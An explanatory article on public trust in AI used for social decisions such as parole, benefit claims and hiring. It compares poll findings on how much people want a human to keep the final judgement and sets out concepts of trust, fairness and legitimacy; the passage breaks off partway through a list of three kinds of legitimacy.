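# Public trust in AI decisions on social matters and the demand for a human final judgement

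## What is the difference between an AI that advises and an AI that decides?

Researchers who study public trust in AI decisions examine how people react when institutions use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide matters such as parole requests, job applications and benefit claims. They also study how much of the decision people want left to a human. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) defines AI as any algorithm or statistical model that performs tasks or makes decisions usually requiring human intelligence, so the term covers simple risk scores as well as chatbots.

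A social decision is an institution's decision that changes a person's rights, opportunities or duties, or sets the rules a community lives under. The decision subject is the person the institution decides about. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) separates decision subjects from users, who work with the system directly. When a doctor reads an AI recommendation, the doctor is the user and the patient is the decision subject. The final judgement is the act that settles the case, made by someone with the power to decide otherwise.

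Some social decisions concern one person, while others bind a whole community. A parole board looks at one prisoner's record, and he can dispute any facts it gets wrong. When a council divides local tax money between road repairs and a library, residents may agree on every fact and still want different things, and measuring accuracy cannot settle what a library is worth to them. For community decisions, it matters whether the people who lose the vote or the budget round still accept the result as fair, which Fulay (2026) calls losers' consent in *AI and Collective Decisions*. Research often studies both kinds of decision together. In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) had respondents rate the legitimacy of decisions on pothole repairs, school funds and police patrols, as well as on parole and individual patients' health services.

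### Four steps of human control

An institution can divide the work between a human and an AI system in four main ways:

- **Human only.** A person decides without any AI involvement.
- **AI-assisted human decision.** A human decides after receiving an AI system's advice.
- **AI decision with human oversight.** The AI system decides, and a human checks the decision and can change it.
- **Full automation.** The AI system decides and no human examines the case before the decision takes effect.

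Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, offered Swiss survey respondents nearly the same four options. The popular phrase "human in the loop" is less precise than these options. Baumann and colleagues use it only when the human keeps the main authority to decide, and use "human on the loop" when the human supervises and can intervene. Waldman and Martin use "human-in-the-loop" for human governance of an algorithmic system in general.

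In an invented example, a council pays housing benefit to tenants whose income over the last three months averages less than £1,800 a month. Its rules let an official leave out a month that is clearly untypical. Carol, who works in a warehouse, earned £1,500 in October, £1,500 in November and £2,550 in December, when the warehouse ran double shifts. Her average is £1,850. The council's AI system cannot recognise an untypical month, so its result is a refusal. An official who knew about the double shifts would leave out December and pay the benefit.

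| Step | What happens to Carol's claim | Who can change the result | Who gives the reasons | Who answers for an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human only | A caseworker reads the payslips and decides | The caseworker | The caseworker | The caseworker and the council |
| AI-assisted human decision | The system advises refusal, and the caseworker decides | The caseworker, by not taking the advice | The caseworker, who may borrow from the advice | The caseworker for following bad advice, the council for choosing the tool |
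| AI decision with human oversight | The system refuses, and an officer checks the refusal | The officer, by overturning it | The system's output supplies them, and the officer adopts or replaces them | The officer for the check, the council for the system |
| Full automation | The system refuses and sends the letter overnight | Nobody before the refusal takes effect | A standard text drawn from the system's output | The council, since no official handled the claim |

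In both middle rows, an official sees Carol's file and can save her claim, but the two officials start from different points. The caseworker who receives advice still has to decide the claim, and until she does, Carol has been neither paid nor refused. The overseeing officer finds a refusal already in place and needs a reason to overturn it. If he is tired or has two hundred files to clear, it is easiest to let the refusal stand.

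The humans in the table also do different jobs. A human who decides first works out the result from the payslips, with or without advice. One who reviews every decision checks whether an existing result should stand. On appeal, a human starts from a complaint and sees only the cases that somebody brings. This third arrangement is compatible with full automation. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, guidance from the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, describes this arrangement, in which the safeguards for a solely automated decision permitted by European law may include a right to obtain human intervention.

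Suppose the council's system wrongly refuses 100 people in Carol's position in a year. A reviewer who reads every refusal could catch all 100 errors. If ten of those people appeal, the appeal officer could catch at most ten, and the other 90 refusals stand. But by the time of an appeal, Carol has explained about December, whereas a reviewer working from the same payslips as the system may never learn of the double shifts.

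### Where the line blurs

To use the scale, an observer must be able to tell who decided, which is not always possible in real procedures. Prisons in Catalonia use a risk-assessment protocol named RisCanvi, which relies on a fixed statistical model and no machine learning. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes how staff interview each inmate at least every six months and enter their findings on preset risk factors. The program then returns a low, medium or high risk of, for example, violent reoffending. About a hundred staff members act as validators, who decide whether that level fits the data. In Spain, a judge considering parole typically receives a report on the prisoner, and according to Euronews (2024) this report includes the RisCanvi conclusions.

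On paper, humans make the decision with the AI program's help. But Jordi Camps, who headed the Catalan administration's rehabilitation service, told AlgorithmWatch that the program's result matches the validators' in at least 95% of cases. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the tool, calls it the centrepiece of the process that leads to a parole petition.

Validators who consider each score carefully could still approve 95% of them. Castillo Ocaranza's research found the tool about as accurate as human experts, and two competent assessors of the same file should agree most of the time. The program also uses judgements that prison staff entered, so some agreement is to be expected. The figure does not show how validators behave when they have good reason to doubt a score, which is when having a human involved matters most. Who formally decides also matters to the inmate, however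 validators behave. AlgorithmWatch reports that he would find it very difficult to appeal against the score, because judges regard the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker.

The line blurs in another way when software works upstream of the human. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, a program ranks their CVs, and a recruiter reads the top 50 and picks one. The employer can truthfully state that a human made the hiring decision. For the 50, that is an AI-assisted human decision. The other 950 went through full automation, since no human looked at their applications before the rejection took effect. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, analyse such multi-stage procedures under Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data-protection rule on solely automated decisions. They point out that an automated early stage can foreclose later outcomes despite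 human input further on, and that it is often unclear where in the chain "the decision" sits. (Courts and regulators have their own tests for when a human's involvement counts.)

Milder forms are common. RisCanvi has a ten-item screening version, and staff apply the full 43-item assessment only to violent offenders, inmates the screening rates as high-risk, and others they think need it. *When is a decision automated?* describes a "visa streaming" tool that the British Home Office ran between 2015 and 2020, which sorted applicants into three risk levels, partly by nationality. The tool supported visa decisions rather than replacing them, but each application reached the decision-maker with a risk level already attached.

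A step on the scale therefore describes one person's case, and the same software can be at different steps for different people. Uncertainty about which step applies can reduce trust. One of the seven decision subjects whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed, a computer engineer who had received an AI-assisted decision on a job application, wanted either a machine or a human to decide entirely, because in a mixture nobody knows whose view takes priority. This is one person's opinion, but it is a reason not to assume that adding a human always reassures people.

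### Trust, acceptance, fairness and legitimacy

Surveys about AI that advises or decides ask people whether they "trust" it or find it "acceptable", "fair" or "legitimate". Reports of the results often treat these four words as one, though the same person could give a different answer to each.

Trust is a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another party, expecting it to act as hoped. Everett and colleagues divide it into performance trust, the belief that a system works reliably, and moral trust, the belief that it is ethical and sincere. They also distinguish trust as an attitude from behaviour. People sometimes say they trust a system they never use, and sometimes follow advice from one they say they distrust. An AI practitioner told Vereschak and colleagues that users may follow a recommendation because they have no other solution. Carol is in a similar position. She needs the rent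 money, so her application to the council is not evidence that she trusts its software.

Acceptance is willingness to have a decision made in a given way. Baumann and colleagues treat trust as one possible predictor of acceptance, not the same thing. Carol might have modest trust in the system and still accept it because it answers overnight, while the caseworkers take nine weeks.

Perceived fairness includes distributive fairness, which concerns the outcome, and procedural fairness, which concerns how the institution reached it. The systematic review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021) describes a study of university admissions in which students who saw either the outcome or the process as fair were less inclined to protest against an automated system. Only procedural fairness made them less likely to leave the university, and only distributive fairness improved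 its reputation.

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide and should be obeyed, even by those the decision goes against. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) distinguish legitimacy, which concerns whether someone should hold a power at all, from fairness, which concerns how they use it. They also warn that people can mistakenly believe a decision-maker is legitimate, a caution that applies to every opinion poll on the subject. They think this mistake is especially likely with automated systems, which seem objective and which people stop questioning once they encounter them every day.

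Waldman and Martin review research, much of it by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people were willing to comply with unfavourable decisions if they thought the process was fair. Later studies of American courts complicate this, since people who disagree with a ruling tend to think the court less legitimate. Fulay's randomised experiment with 181 participants gives some support to the older view. All of them faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, and those who used a display of other people's experiences on the issue perceived more legitimacy.

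Surveys merge these ideas partly because people's answers about them tend to move together. In a pilot with fewer than 60 participants, *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021) found a correlation of 0.78 between procedural fairness and the trustworthiness of the decision-maker. Each rating therefore accounts for about 61% of the variation in the other (0.78 squared), which still leaves room for many people to answer the two questions differently. Loose definitions make the ideas harder to separate. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a review of 83 empirical papers on trust in AI-assisted decisions, many of which defined trust incompletely or not at all.

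Better studies measure trust separately from related attitudes such as perceived fairness and legitimacy. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), participants rated an algorithm's fairness, its objectivity, their trust in it and their support for it on four separate scales. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, measured legitimacy, procedural justice and trust in AI as distinct outcomes among 1,800 participants. But even they define legitimacy at one point as the perceived fairness of authorities, so readers have to check the questions as well as the labels.

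### Believing an AI accurate and refusing its judgement

Suppose an audit finds that the council's system decides 97% of claims correctly. Carol can believe this and still consistently object, because the figure describes all claims together and she knows something about December that nobody asked her about. "Correctly" also means correctly by some standard. If the firm that built the system chose to average three months and ignore untypical ones, its engineers made a piece of welfare policy, and a higher accuracy score would not give them the authority to do so. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that outside experts often gain this sort of power through automation without anyone having authorised it.

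Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that a decision looks arbitrary to people who cannot tell why the system made it, even when it is right. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) gives the example of a benefits system that could classify every claim correctly while leaving claimants no meaningful way to challenge the rule. On this view, explanation and review would still matter if machines stopped making mistakes, because they identify who holds the authority and keep the decision open to revision.

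Trust also depends on whether people see an AI as moral. Everett and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. These could be more efficient than soldiers, but people strongly distrust them, largely because they consider the weapons less moral.

These arguments explain how the refusal can be coherent, but they do not establish how many people refuse for these reasons, or that only a human decision would satisfy them. Where explaining every output is infeasible, Abiri proposes published principles for the system, short letters of reasons in plain language when much is at stake, and a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. A claimant who would be content with these measures does not object to machine decisions in themselves.

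## Which decisions about individuals would people let an AI make?

Fewer than 10% of American adults would let an AI decide on its own who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. For each of these decisions, 45% to 54% want AI kept out entirely. These figures come from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a polling project led by researchers at Rutgers University, which surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. The university's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* also reports that 34% would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making them, and 26% would allow this for parole.

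Many Americans therefore object to any use of AI in these decisions, including as an adviser. On parole, nearly twice as many people would exclude AI altogether as would accept its help. The three parole shares add up to less than 90%, so more than a tenth of respondents gave some other answer. They may have been unsure, or may have wanted AI to decide under human supervision.

PureSpectrum, a market-research company, recruited respondents online until it had filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region. The researchers then weighted the answers to match the population on those traits and on education, internet use and urban or rural residence. This is a nonprobability sample, so respondents were not chosen at random. People who answer online surveys may like technology more than others of the same age and education do. If so, the true share who would let AI decide could be even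 lower.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a stricter method, dialling random phone numbers to reach 1,397 adults in March 2026. Asked to suppose that an AI tool had been proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, only 3% said they would rely on the AI alone. Support for AI acting alone was below 10% in both polls, although they used different methods and asked different medical questions.

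### How the answer options change the result

The two polls differ much more on how many people want AI kept out. In the Quinnipiac poll, 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% preferred a combination of human and AI. Part of this difference comes from the subject, since a scan either contains a tumour or does not, while nobody can look up the correct order in which patients should receive surgery. Quinnipiac also told people to assume that the AI was better and offered them "a combination", which is easy to like because people can choose it without deciding which to follow when the doctor and the program disagree.

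The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison because the same people answered two differently worded questions about the same seven decisions. In July and August 2023, 1,488 respondents rated how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each decision. Averaged over the seven, 52% of answers were "not acceptable at all" or "rather not acceptable". Respondents also chose the best way to make each decision from the four steps of human control. Only 26% of these answers were for a human working without AI, so about half of the apparent opposition to AI disappeared when people could choose advice or oversight.

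About 32% found a decision by an AI acceptable, and about 33% chose to let the AI decide when given four options. But most of that 33% wanted a human to check every decision, and only 7% chose AI alone. Because these figures are averages, they cannot prove that the same people gave both answers, but they suggest that many people who call an AI decision acceptable are imagining that a human checks it.

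Some polls don't let people say they would take advice from an AI but make the final decision themselves. In December 2025, YouGov asked 1,187 British adults which tasks they would never trust AI with. Sixty-four percent named financial decisions, and 62% named driving a vehicle without human oversight. A woman who wants an AI's view on her pension but wants to make the final decision herself would look either opposed to AI or willing to let it control her savings, depending on whether she named financial decisions.

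| Poll | Decision | What people could answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, Britain, 2025 | Financial decisions | Pick the tasks you would never trust AI with | 64% picked it |
| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland, 2023 | Average of seven decisions | How acceptable a decision by an AI would be | 52% unacceptable, 32% acceptable |
| Baumann and colleagues, Switzerland, 2023 | Average of the same seven | Four steps from AI only to human only | 26% human only, 67% a mixture, 7% AI only |
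| Rutgers University, US, 2026 | Hiring | Options included a final call, help only, and no AI | 45% to 54% no AI, 34% help only, under 10% final call |
| Quinnipiac University, US, 2026 | Reading scans, with the AI proven more accurate | AI alone, human alone, or both | 14% human alone, 81% both, 3% AI alone |

The share of people who would exclude AI ranges from 14% to 64% in this table, so a headline about how many people "reject AI decisions" means little without the question they were asked. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of polling research, reports that poll results generally depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. Support for AI deciding with no human present varies far less. It is 3%, 7% and under 10% in three rows that cover different countries, years and decisions.

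Small changes in wording matter even within one poll. YouGov found that 28% of Britons trust AI to provide information or recommendations, while 14% trust it to make decisions or take actions. (YouGov's list of key findings gives the second figure as 18%, which does not match its detailed breakdown.) In the same poll, 72% would never trust AI to act on their behalf "without prior approval for each action". Because the condition applies to each action, someone who would happily approve a week's purchases at once could still be among the 72%.

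### Which decisions people guard most

Baumann and colleagues asked about seven decisions:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting a liability-insurance premium from someone's claims history
- granting a loan on the basis of credit history
- making a medical diagnosis from patient data
- choosing a person for a job interview from a CV
- ending a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

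Acceptance of AI was lowest for prisoner release, ending therapy and hiring, and much higher for detecting fake news and setting insurance premiums. Only about 3% would accept AI without human oversight for ending therapy, whereas around 40% found AI entirely acceptable for detecting fake news. About 40% of the 2023 Swiss respondents wanted only humans to decide on prisoner release, ending therapy, hiring and medical diagnosis, the four decisions where people were most reluctant to accept AI. That is not far below the 45% to 54% in the American poll three years later. Much of the apparent contrast between the two countries arises because the Swiss average includes decisions for which people accepted AI more readily.

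The stakes of a decision may partly explain how reluctant people are to let an AI make it, but they do not explain the whole order. A wrong decision to end therapy can kill someone, while a wrong insurance premium costs money. Yet people were at least as reluctant to let an AI decide who gets a job interview as to let it make a diagnosis, which usually matters more. Quinnipiac also found that 80% of Americans would be unwilling to have a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules, even though no single entry on a work schedule is a grave matter.

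The discretion involved in hiring helps to explain why people are less willing to leave it to an AI. An insurer can write down how past claims determine a premium, and anyone who applies the rule will get the same number. No such rule exists for choosing the best candidate, so two good recruiters may read the same CVs and invite different people. Baumann and colleagues connect their results to earlier research by Castelo and co-authors, who found that people trust algorithms less for subjective tasks.

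The moral content of a decision seems to affect people's trust in AI separately from its difficulty. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American citizens how AI compares with professionals at various tasks. Thirty-eight percent thought AI was worse at diagnosing medical conditions, 50% at choosing job candidates, 57% at judging court cases, and 58% at making complex ethical decisions. Diagnosis takes years to learn, so difficulty for humans alone does not explain these differences. Respondents also expect AI to improve more at diagnosis than at judging court cases. The share who think AI is better than professionals at diagnosis is 22% today, and 31% think it will be in ten years. For court cases, the share rises only from 10% to 13%.

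In that YouGov survey, 32% thought AI was at least equal to professionals at choosing job candidates, while under 10% in the Rutgers poll would let it make the final hiring decision. The samples differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a sizeable group think AI is as good as a recruiter and would still not let it decide.

Decisions also differ in whether they can be reversed. A social network can restore a post it wrongly removed, and an insurer can refund a premium. A parole board cannot undo a crime by someone it released, or give back a year to an inmate it wrongly kept in prison. The British answers are consistent with people accepting AI more readily when a decision can be reversed. Only 38% would never trust AI to officiate in professional sport and 42% would never trust it with travel decisions, against 64% for financial decisions. Many travel bookings can be cancelled,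 though less is also at stake in them.

The evidence for these four features is only suggestive, because the pollsters did not vary them one at a time. Prisoner release involves high stakes, a moral judgement, wide discretion and irreversible harm, so any of these could explain its low acceptance. Carol's housing-benefit claim falls in the middle on these features. The income test is a formula and the council can pay arrears, but deciding whether December was untypical takes discretion, and arrears do not help if her landlord has already evicted her.

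Financial decisions are the hardest domain in which to tell whether people would let an AI decide. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, ran an experiment inside an online survey of 2,100 people in Hungary. They randomly assigned people to read about either decisions with human involvement or automated decision-making (a split ballot). Each person saw only one version, so a side-by-side comparison could not lead them to favour the human. People trusted the human version more for medical diagnosis, hiring and transport, but not for financial investment.

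This does not necessarily contradict the finding that 64% of Britons would never trust AI with financial decisions, because the two studies measured different things. A Hungarian who distrusts human financial advisers and machines equally would show no preference for the human, but could still have given the same answer as the British majority. An investment also produces a number that both sides can check later, unlike a hiring decision. In their abstract, Orbán and Stefkovics describe the machine version both as decisions that automation "supported" and as decisions that it made, so we cannot tell how much of the lost trust comes from machines advising and how much from machines deciding.

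### Who is more willing to let an AI decide

Swiss respondents with more education were more accepting of AI decisions in 2023, though the difference was modest. On a five-point scale, university graduates scored 0.15 points higher than people with advanced vocational or similar qualifications, and people with only general education scored 0.16 points lower, after adjustment for age, gender, language, digital skills and politics. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was therefore about 0.3 points. In 2022 the gaps were smaller, and Baumann and colleagues could not distinguish them from chance. Graduates' views hardly changed between the two years, while people with less education became more critical.

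Gender made no clear difference to average acceptance overall, but women were more sceptical than men about AI in diagnosis and in decisions to end therapy. The gap grew between 2022 and 2023, as women's acceptance fell significantly in five of the seven scenarios and men's fell significantly only for loans. French speakers were also less accepting than German speakers, and their acceptance dropped in the medical scenarios.

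The effect of knowing about technology is less certain. In Hungary, the preference for human involvement was weaker among people who understood AI well, worried little about privacy or had an open personality. The Swiss researchers found no significant link with digital skills, but their scale measured familiarity with terms such as "phishing", "cache" and "PDF", which someone can know without understanding how a risk score works.

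Polls differ on whether young adults view AI more positively than other adults do. In Britain, 20% of 18- to 24-year-olds express some trust in AI to make decisions or take actions, compared with 14% of all adults. In the United States, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026, 47% of those under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. The Annenberg researchers did not ask whether AI should make decisions about individuals, so their figures show only general attitudes towards AI.

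In the United States, Republicans overtook Democrats in their confidence in AI within two years. Rutgers University found in late 2024 that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46%. The speed of this reversal suggests that some of this confidence depends on who is in power and which companies seem close to them. The parties agree more on policy, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict regulation.

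### Does using AI weaken the refusal?

People who refuse an unfamiliar technology often relent once they have it at home, so one might expect refusal to fade as AI spreads. The Swiss survey is a useful test, because OpenAI released ChatGPT between its two waves. The first wave, in January and February 2022, had 1,514 respondents. By the second, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT themselves and fewer than 4% had never heard of it. Averaged over all seven scenarios, the preferred way of deciding changed as follows:

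| Preferred way to decide | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 7.90% | 6.67% |
| AI decision with human oversight | 29.98% | 26.07% |
| AI-assisted human decision | 42.08% | 40.61% |
| Human only | 18.04% | 25.52% |
| Don't know | 2.00% | 1.14% |

Support for human-only decisions rose by more than seven points. Support for AI decisions with human oversight fell the most, by almost four points, while support for AI as an adviser hardly fell. Opinion moved towards human decisions even in the areas that people delegate most readily. On a scale from 1 (AI only) to 4 (human only), the average answer rose from 2.33 to 2.58 for insurance premiums and from 2.55 to 2.81 for loans.

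Acceptance also fell significantly in most of the seven scenarios, and Baumann and colleagues report no significant rise in any. They count four significant drops in the caption to their main chart but five in their text. They may have confused this result with the number of scenarios in which people wanted more human control, which they also count as five.

Two surveys 17 months apart cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. Swiss newspapers and politicians were also talking about AI much more by 2023, and people who had never used a chatbot heard the warnings. The researchers did not report whether the people who turned against AI decisions were those who had tried ChatGPT. The surveys do rule out the possibility that greater familiarity quickly made the Swiss public more willing to let AI make decisions.

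Newer American figures suggest the same, though no pollster has asked Americans the Swiss question every year. The share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in summer 2026. Rutgers University put it at 68% in summer 2025. That year, its researchers also reported that 7% to 9% of New Jersey residents would let AI make final decisions on loans, parole, medical priority, college admission or hiring. The national share in 2026 was under 10%. New Jersey is only one state, but its residents used AI slightly more than other Americans did, and there is no sign that willingness to let AI make these decisions grew along with use.

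General attitudes toward AI stayed flat or got worse. Quinnipiac University found that 21% of Americans trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time in March 2026, about the same as in April 2025, although the share using AI to research topics had risen from 37% to 51%. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew Research Center (2026) reported that Americans were using chatbots more than ever, and The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) gives Pew's figures as 49% who use them and 40% who think AI will hurt society.

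Some of the growth in AI use is less solid than it looks, because the share of people who have ever used AI almost never falls. Anyone who has tried a chatbot once is always counted. The Annenberg researchers instead asked about the past month, and interviewed mostly the same people twice in 2026. Between February–March and June–July, the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%.

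At any one moment, however, users are more favourable to AI than non-users. In early 2026 the Annenberg researchers asked how AI would change the effectiveness of government services. Among heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month, 36% expected a good effect and 24% a bad one, compared with 12% and 40% of non-users. On other subjects the two groups hardly differed. For example, 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expected AI to harm privacy and data security.

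AI users are more favourable than non-users, yet more use does not produce a more favourable public. An invented population of 100 people shows how both can be true. At the start, 50 of them use AI, and ten of these users would let it make final decisions. None of the 50 non-users would. Then 22 non-users start using AI because their work requires it, but they still would not let it make final decisions. There are now 72 users, but still only ten people who would let AI decide. The share of users who would let it decide has fallen from 20% to 14%, which is still higher than the zero among non-users.

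Something like this may be happening in the United States. Thirty-one percent of employed Americans told the Rutgers researchers that their job requires AI, and 48% of daily users are worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Frequent users also don't understand AI much better than adults overall. Among daily users, 82% say they know the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But when asked to mark 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, daily users got 49% right, and the average for everyone was 48%.

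### What people already hand over

Another way to test the refusal is to ask people about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. The researchers wrote 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person rated one random task from each area, from 0 (none of it) to 4 (the entire task).

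Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Personal finance averaged 2.07, medicine and physical health 1.95, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 25% of answers about communication but only 10% of those about medicine. All the participants had used AI before, and 62% had a positive attitude towards it, so the general public would probably delegate less.

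People who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, scoring 0.16 points higher on the five-point scale after adjustment for other factors. How often they used chatbots in general made no significant difference. Experience with AI may therefore increase willingness only for the task involved, so asking a chatbot for recipes would not make someone more willing to accept an algorithm's parole decision. The cause could also run the other way, since people who wanted to hand off a task had more reason to try AI on it.

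Trust mattered more than experience, with each additional point of trust in the agent associated with almost half a point more delegation. Respondents also said how much each task affected their own long-term well-being or identity, and how much it affected the well-being of people close to them. Neither answer predicted delegation once the model included the other factors. This is some evidence against the idea that people refuse to delegate because the stakes are high. However, high stakes may lower people's trust in an agent, in which case the effect of stakes would show up in the model as an effect of trust.

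Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while a human keeps oversight or the final say. Their respondents' answers support only part of this. When the researchers asked people open to some automation to describe how the AI should work, people asked for help or collaboration in 66% of the usable answers, and for the AI to carry out the task itself in 48%. They explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override in only 9%, far below the 72% of Britons who insist on prior approval. The groups differ, but so do the questions, since YouGov mentioned approval and the American respondents had to think of it themselves. Some may also have assumed that an agent working for them would ask for approval.

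Delegating a task to an agent differs from being subject to an institution's decision. A traveller who lets an agent book her flight chose the agent, told it what she wanted and can stop using it, while a parole applicant has none of this control over the software used in his case. Someone can therefore consistently let an agent run her calendar and oppose automated parole.

What people do with AI answers is less consistent with what they tell pollsters. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 30% of Americans had used AI for health advice, while 42% had not and would not consider it. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) presents a poll of 1,501 adults from late May. According to the network's founder, Tammy Haddad, more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. Some of those answers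 will have been about minor matters such as cooking times, and the people who acted on them could have decided otherwise, so each was formally a human decision with AI advice. But a person who follows an answer without checking it is doing what people object to in an official who approves every score.

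## Would people let AI make political and community decisions?

In a 2025 round of the Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations on AI held online by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, 58% of participants trusted their AI chatbot to act in their best interests, while 28% trusted elected officials to do so. In a later round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Yet when the organisers asked for the best way to handle community decisions, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them.

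According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, participants join through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research, and spend 15 to 60 minutes answering questions on Remesh, a platform for group discussion. Round 9, the source of the 3.7%, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. All of them needed reliable internet access, 67% were under 35, and as a group they were more urban and digitally engaged than the world's population. The project warns that this is not a nationally representative poll, although its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes its participants as "a representative sample of the globe".

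People who use AI tend to view it more favourably than others do, so these participants probably trust chatbots more than the general public does. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), a paper the project worked on with the UK's AI Security Institute, cites several surveys in which most people did not trust AI to provide medical care or legal advice, and another in which trust in AI was about as low as trust in politicians. But the same bias makes the 3.7% harder to dismiss, since even people this comfortable with AI rarely want it to decide for them.

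### What the 58% figure measured

The project has published the 58% figure with two meanings. *How the World Lives with AI*, its report on the 2025 rounds, reports that 58% of people "trust AI chatbots more than elected representatives". *Democracy and AI*, its review of the same year, reports that 58% agreed AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local elected representatives.

*A global snapshot of trust and AI* explains that people rated how far they trusted chatbots to look after their interests, and rated faith and community leaders in the same way. *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, a Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter article about Round 4, reports 58% for chatbots and 28% for elected officials. Participants probably rated each separately, without having to choose between a chatbot and a politician, so 58% would be the share who trust chatbots.

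The claim about better decisions looks like a mistake. The project asked that question too, and its other pages put agreement at 37% or 38%. *How the World Lives with AI* gives the 37% directly after the 58%. The two results may have been mixed up because the *Global snapshot* discusses better decisions under a heading about trust. It also says that the global public "consistently reported" that AI could make better decisions, but most participants did not agree.

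The first wording, that 58% trust chatbots more, does not follow from separate ratings either. If 58 out of 100 people trust chatbots and 28 trust officials, the number who trust chatbots but not officials could be anywhere from 30 (if all 28 also trust chatbots) to 58 (if none of them do). Finding the actual number would require each person's answers to both questions.

Round 4 also produced an unusually high result. *People are relying on AI for emotional support* combined three rounds from 2025 and found that 50% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, while the project's index for the year gives 55%. Chatbots are still well ahead of elected officials, but the lead is less certain than the headline suggests.

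The finding of an older European survey also changed when it was reported elsewhere. The Center for the Governance of Change found in 2019 that 25% of Europeans were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. But a person can favour letting AI make some important decisions and still want politicians to make the rest.

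### What people choose when they can decide for themselves

In Round 9, 49.7% of participants wanted an AI to help them understand the issues but wanted to make the decision themselves. Only 8.4% wanted a human to decide on their behalf, so most of those who turned down the AI did not want a politician or official to decide instead. The project does not report how the remaining 38% answered.

About nine in ten people who agreed that AI could make better decisions than representatives did not choose to let it decide, even assuming that everyone in the 3.7% who did choose this also agreed. The Round 6 results were similar. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 38% thought AI could make better decisions than their representatives, and about 80% preferred AI systems that ask permission before acting when the stakes are high. Those figures add up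 to 118%, so at least roughly 18% of participants must have held both views.

The 49.7% should not be read purely as support for AI, because the option combined AI help with a personal say in the decision. Someone who cares only about having a say might have picked it too. But participants also preferred AI help to human help when the project asked about particular kinds of decision:

| Community decision | Want help from an AI | Want help from a human |
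|---|---|---|
| Local services | 46.7% | 35.8% |
| Spending local taxes or resources | 47.8% | 28.0% |
| Everyday administrative decisions | 45.4% | 27.2% |
| Rules for online content | 40.9% | 22.2% |

Participants therefore objected to particular uses of AI, and a general dislike of machines cannot explain why so few chose an AI decision. Even when told to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. Many agreed that humans should decide because humans are the ones affected.

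About a third of participants did not rule out an AI that sets common rules, and 33.0% would rather have an AI apply existing rules and reach an answer quickly than hold a longer meeting in person. While 38.0% would use AI to find common ground whenever it might be useful, only 13.5% would make that common ground the basis for new policies or rules. An AI that writes a parking rule, rather than applying an existing one, sets limits that people would otherwise set.

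### Three kinds of legitimacy

Political scientists distinguish three reasons why people might accept a government's decisions as legitimate:

- **Input legitimacy** depends on who is represented, and whether citizens can influence the decision through elections, debate and other kinds of participation.
- **Throughput legitimacy** depends on how the institution makes the decision, including whether the process is open and someone answers for it.
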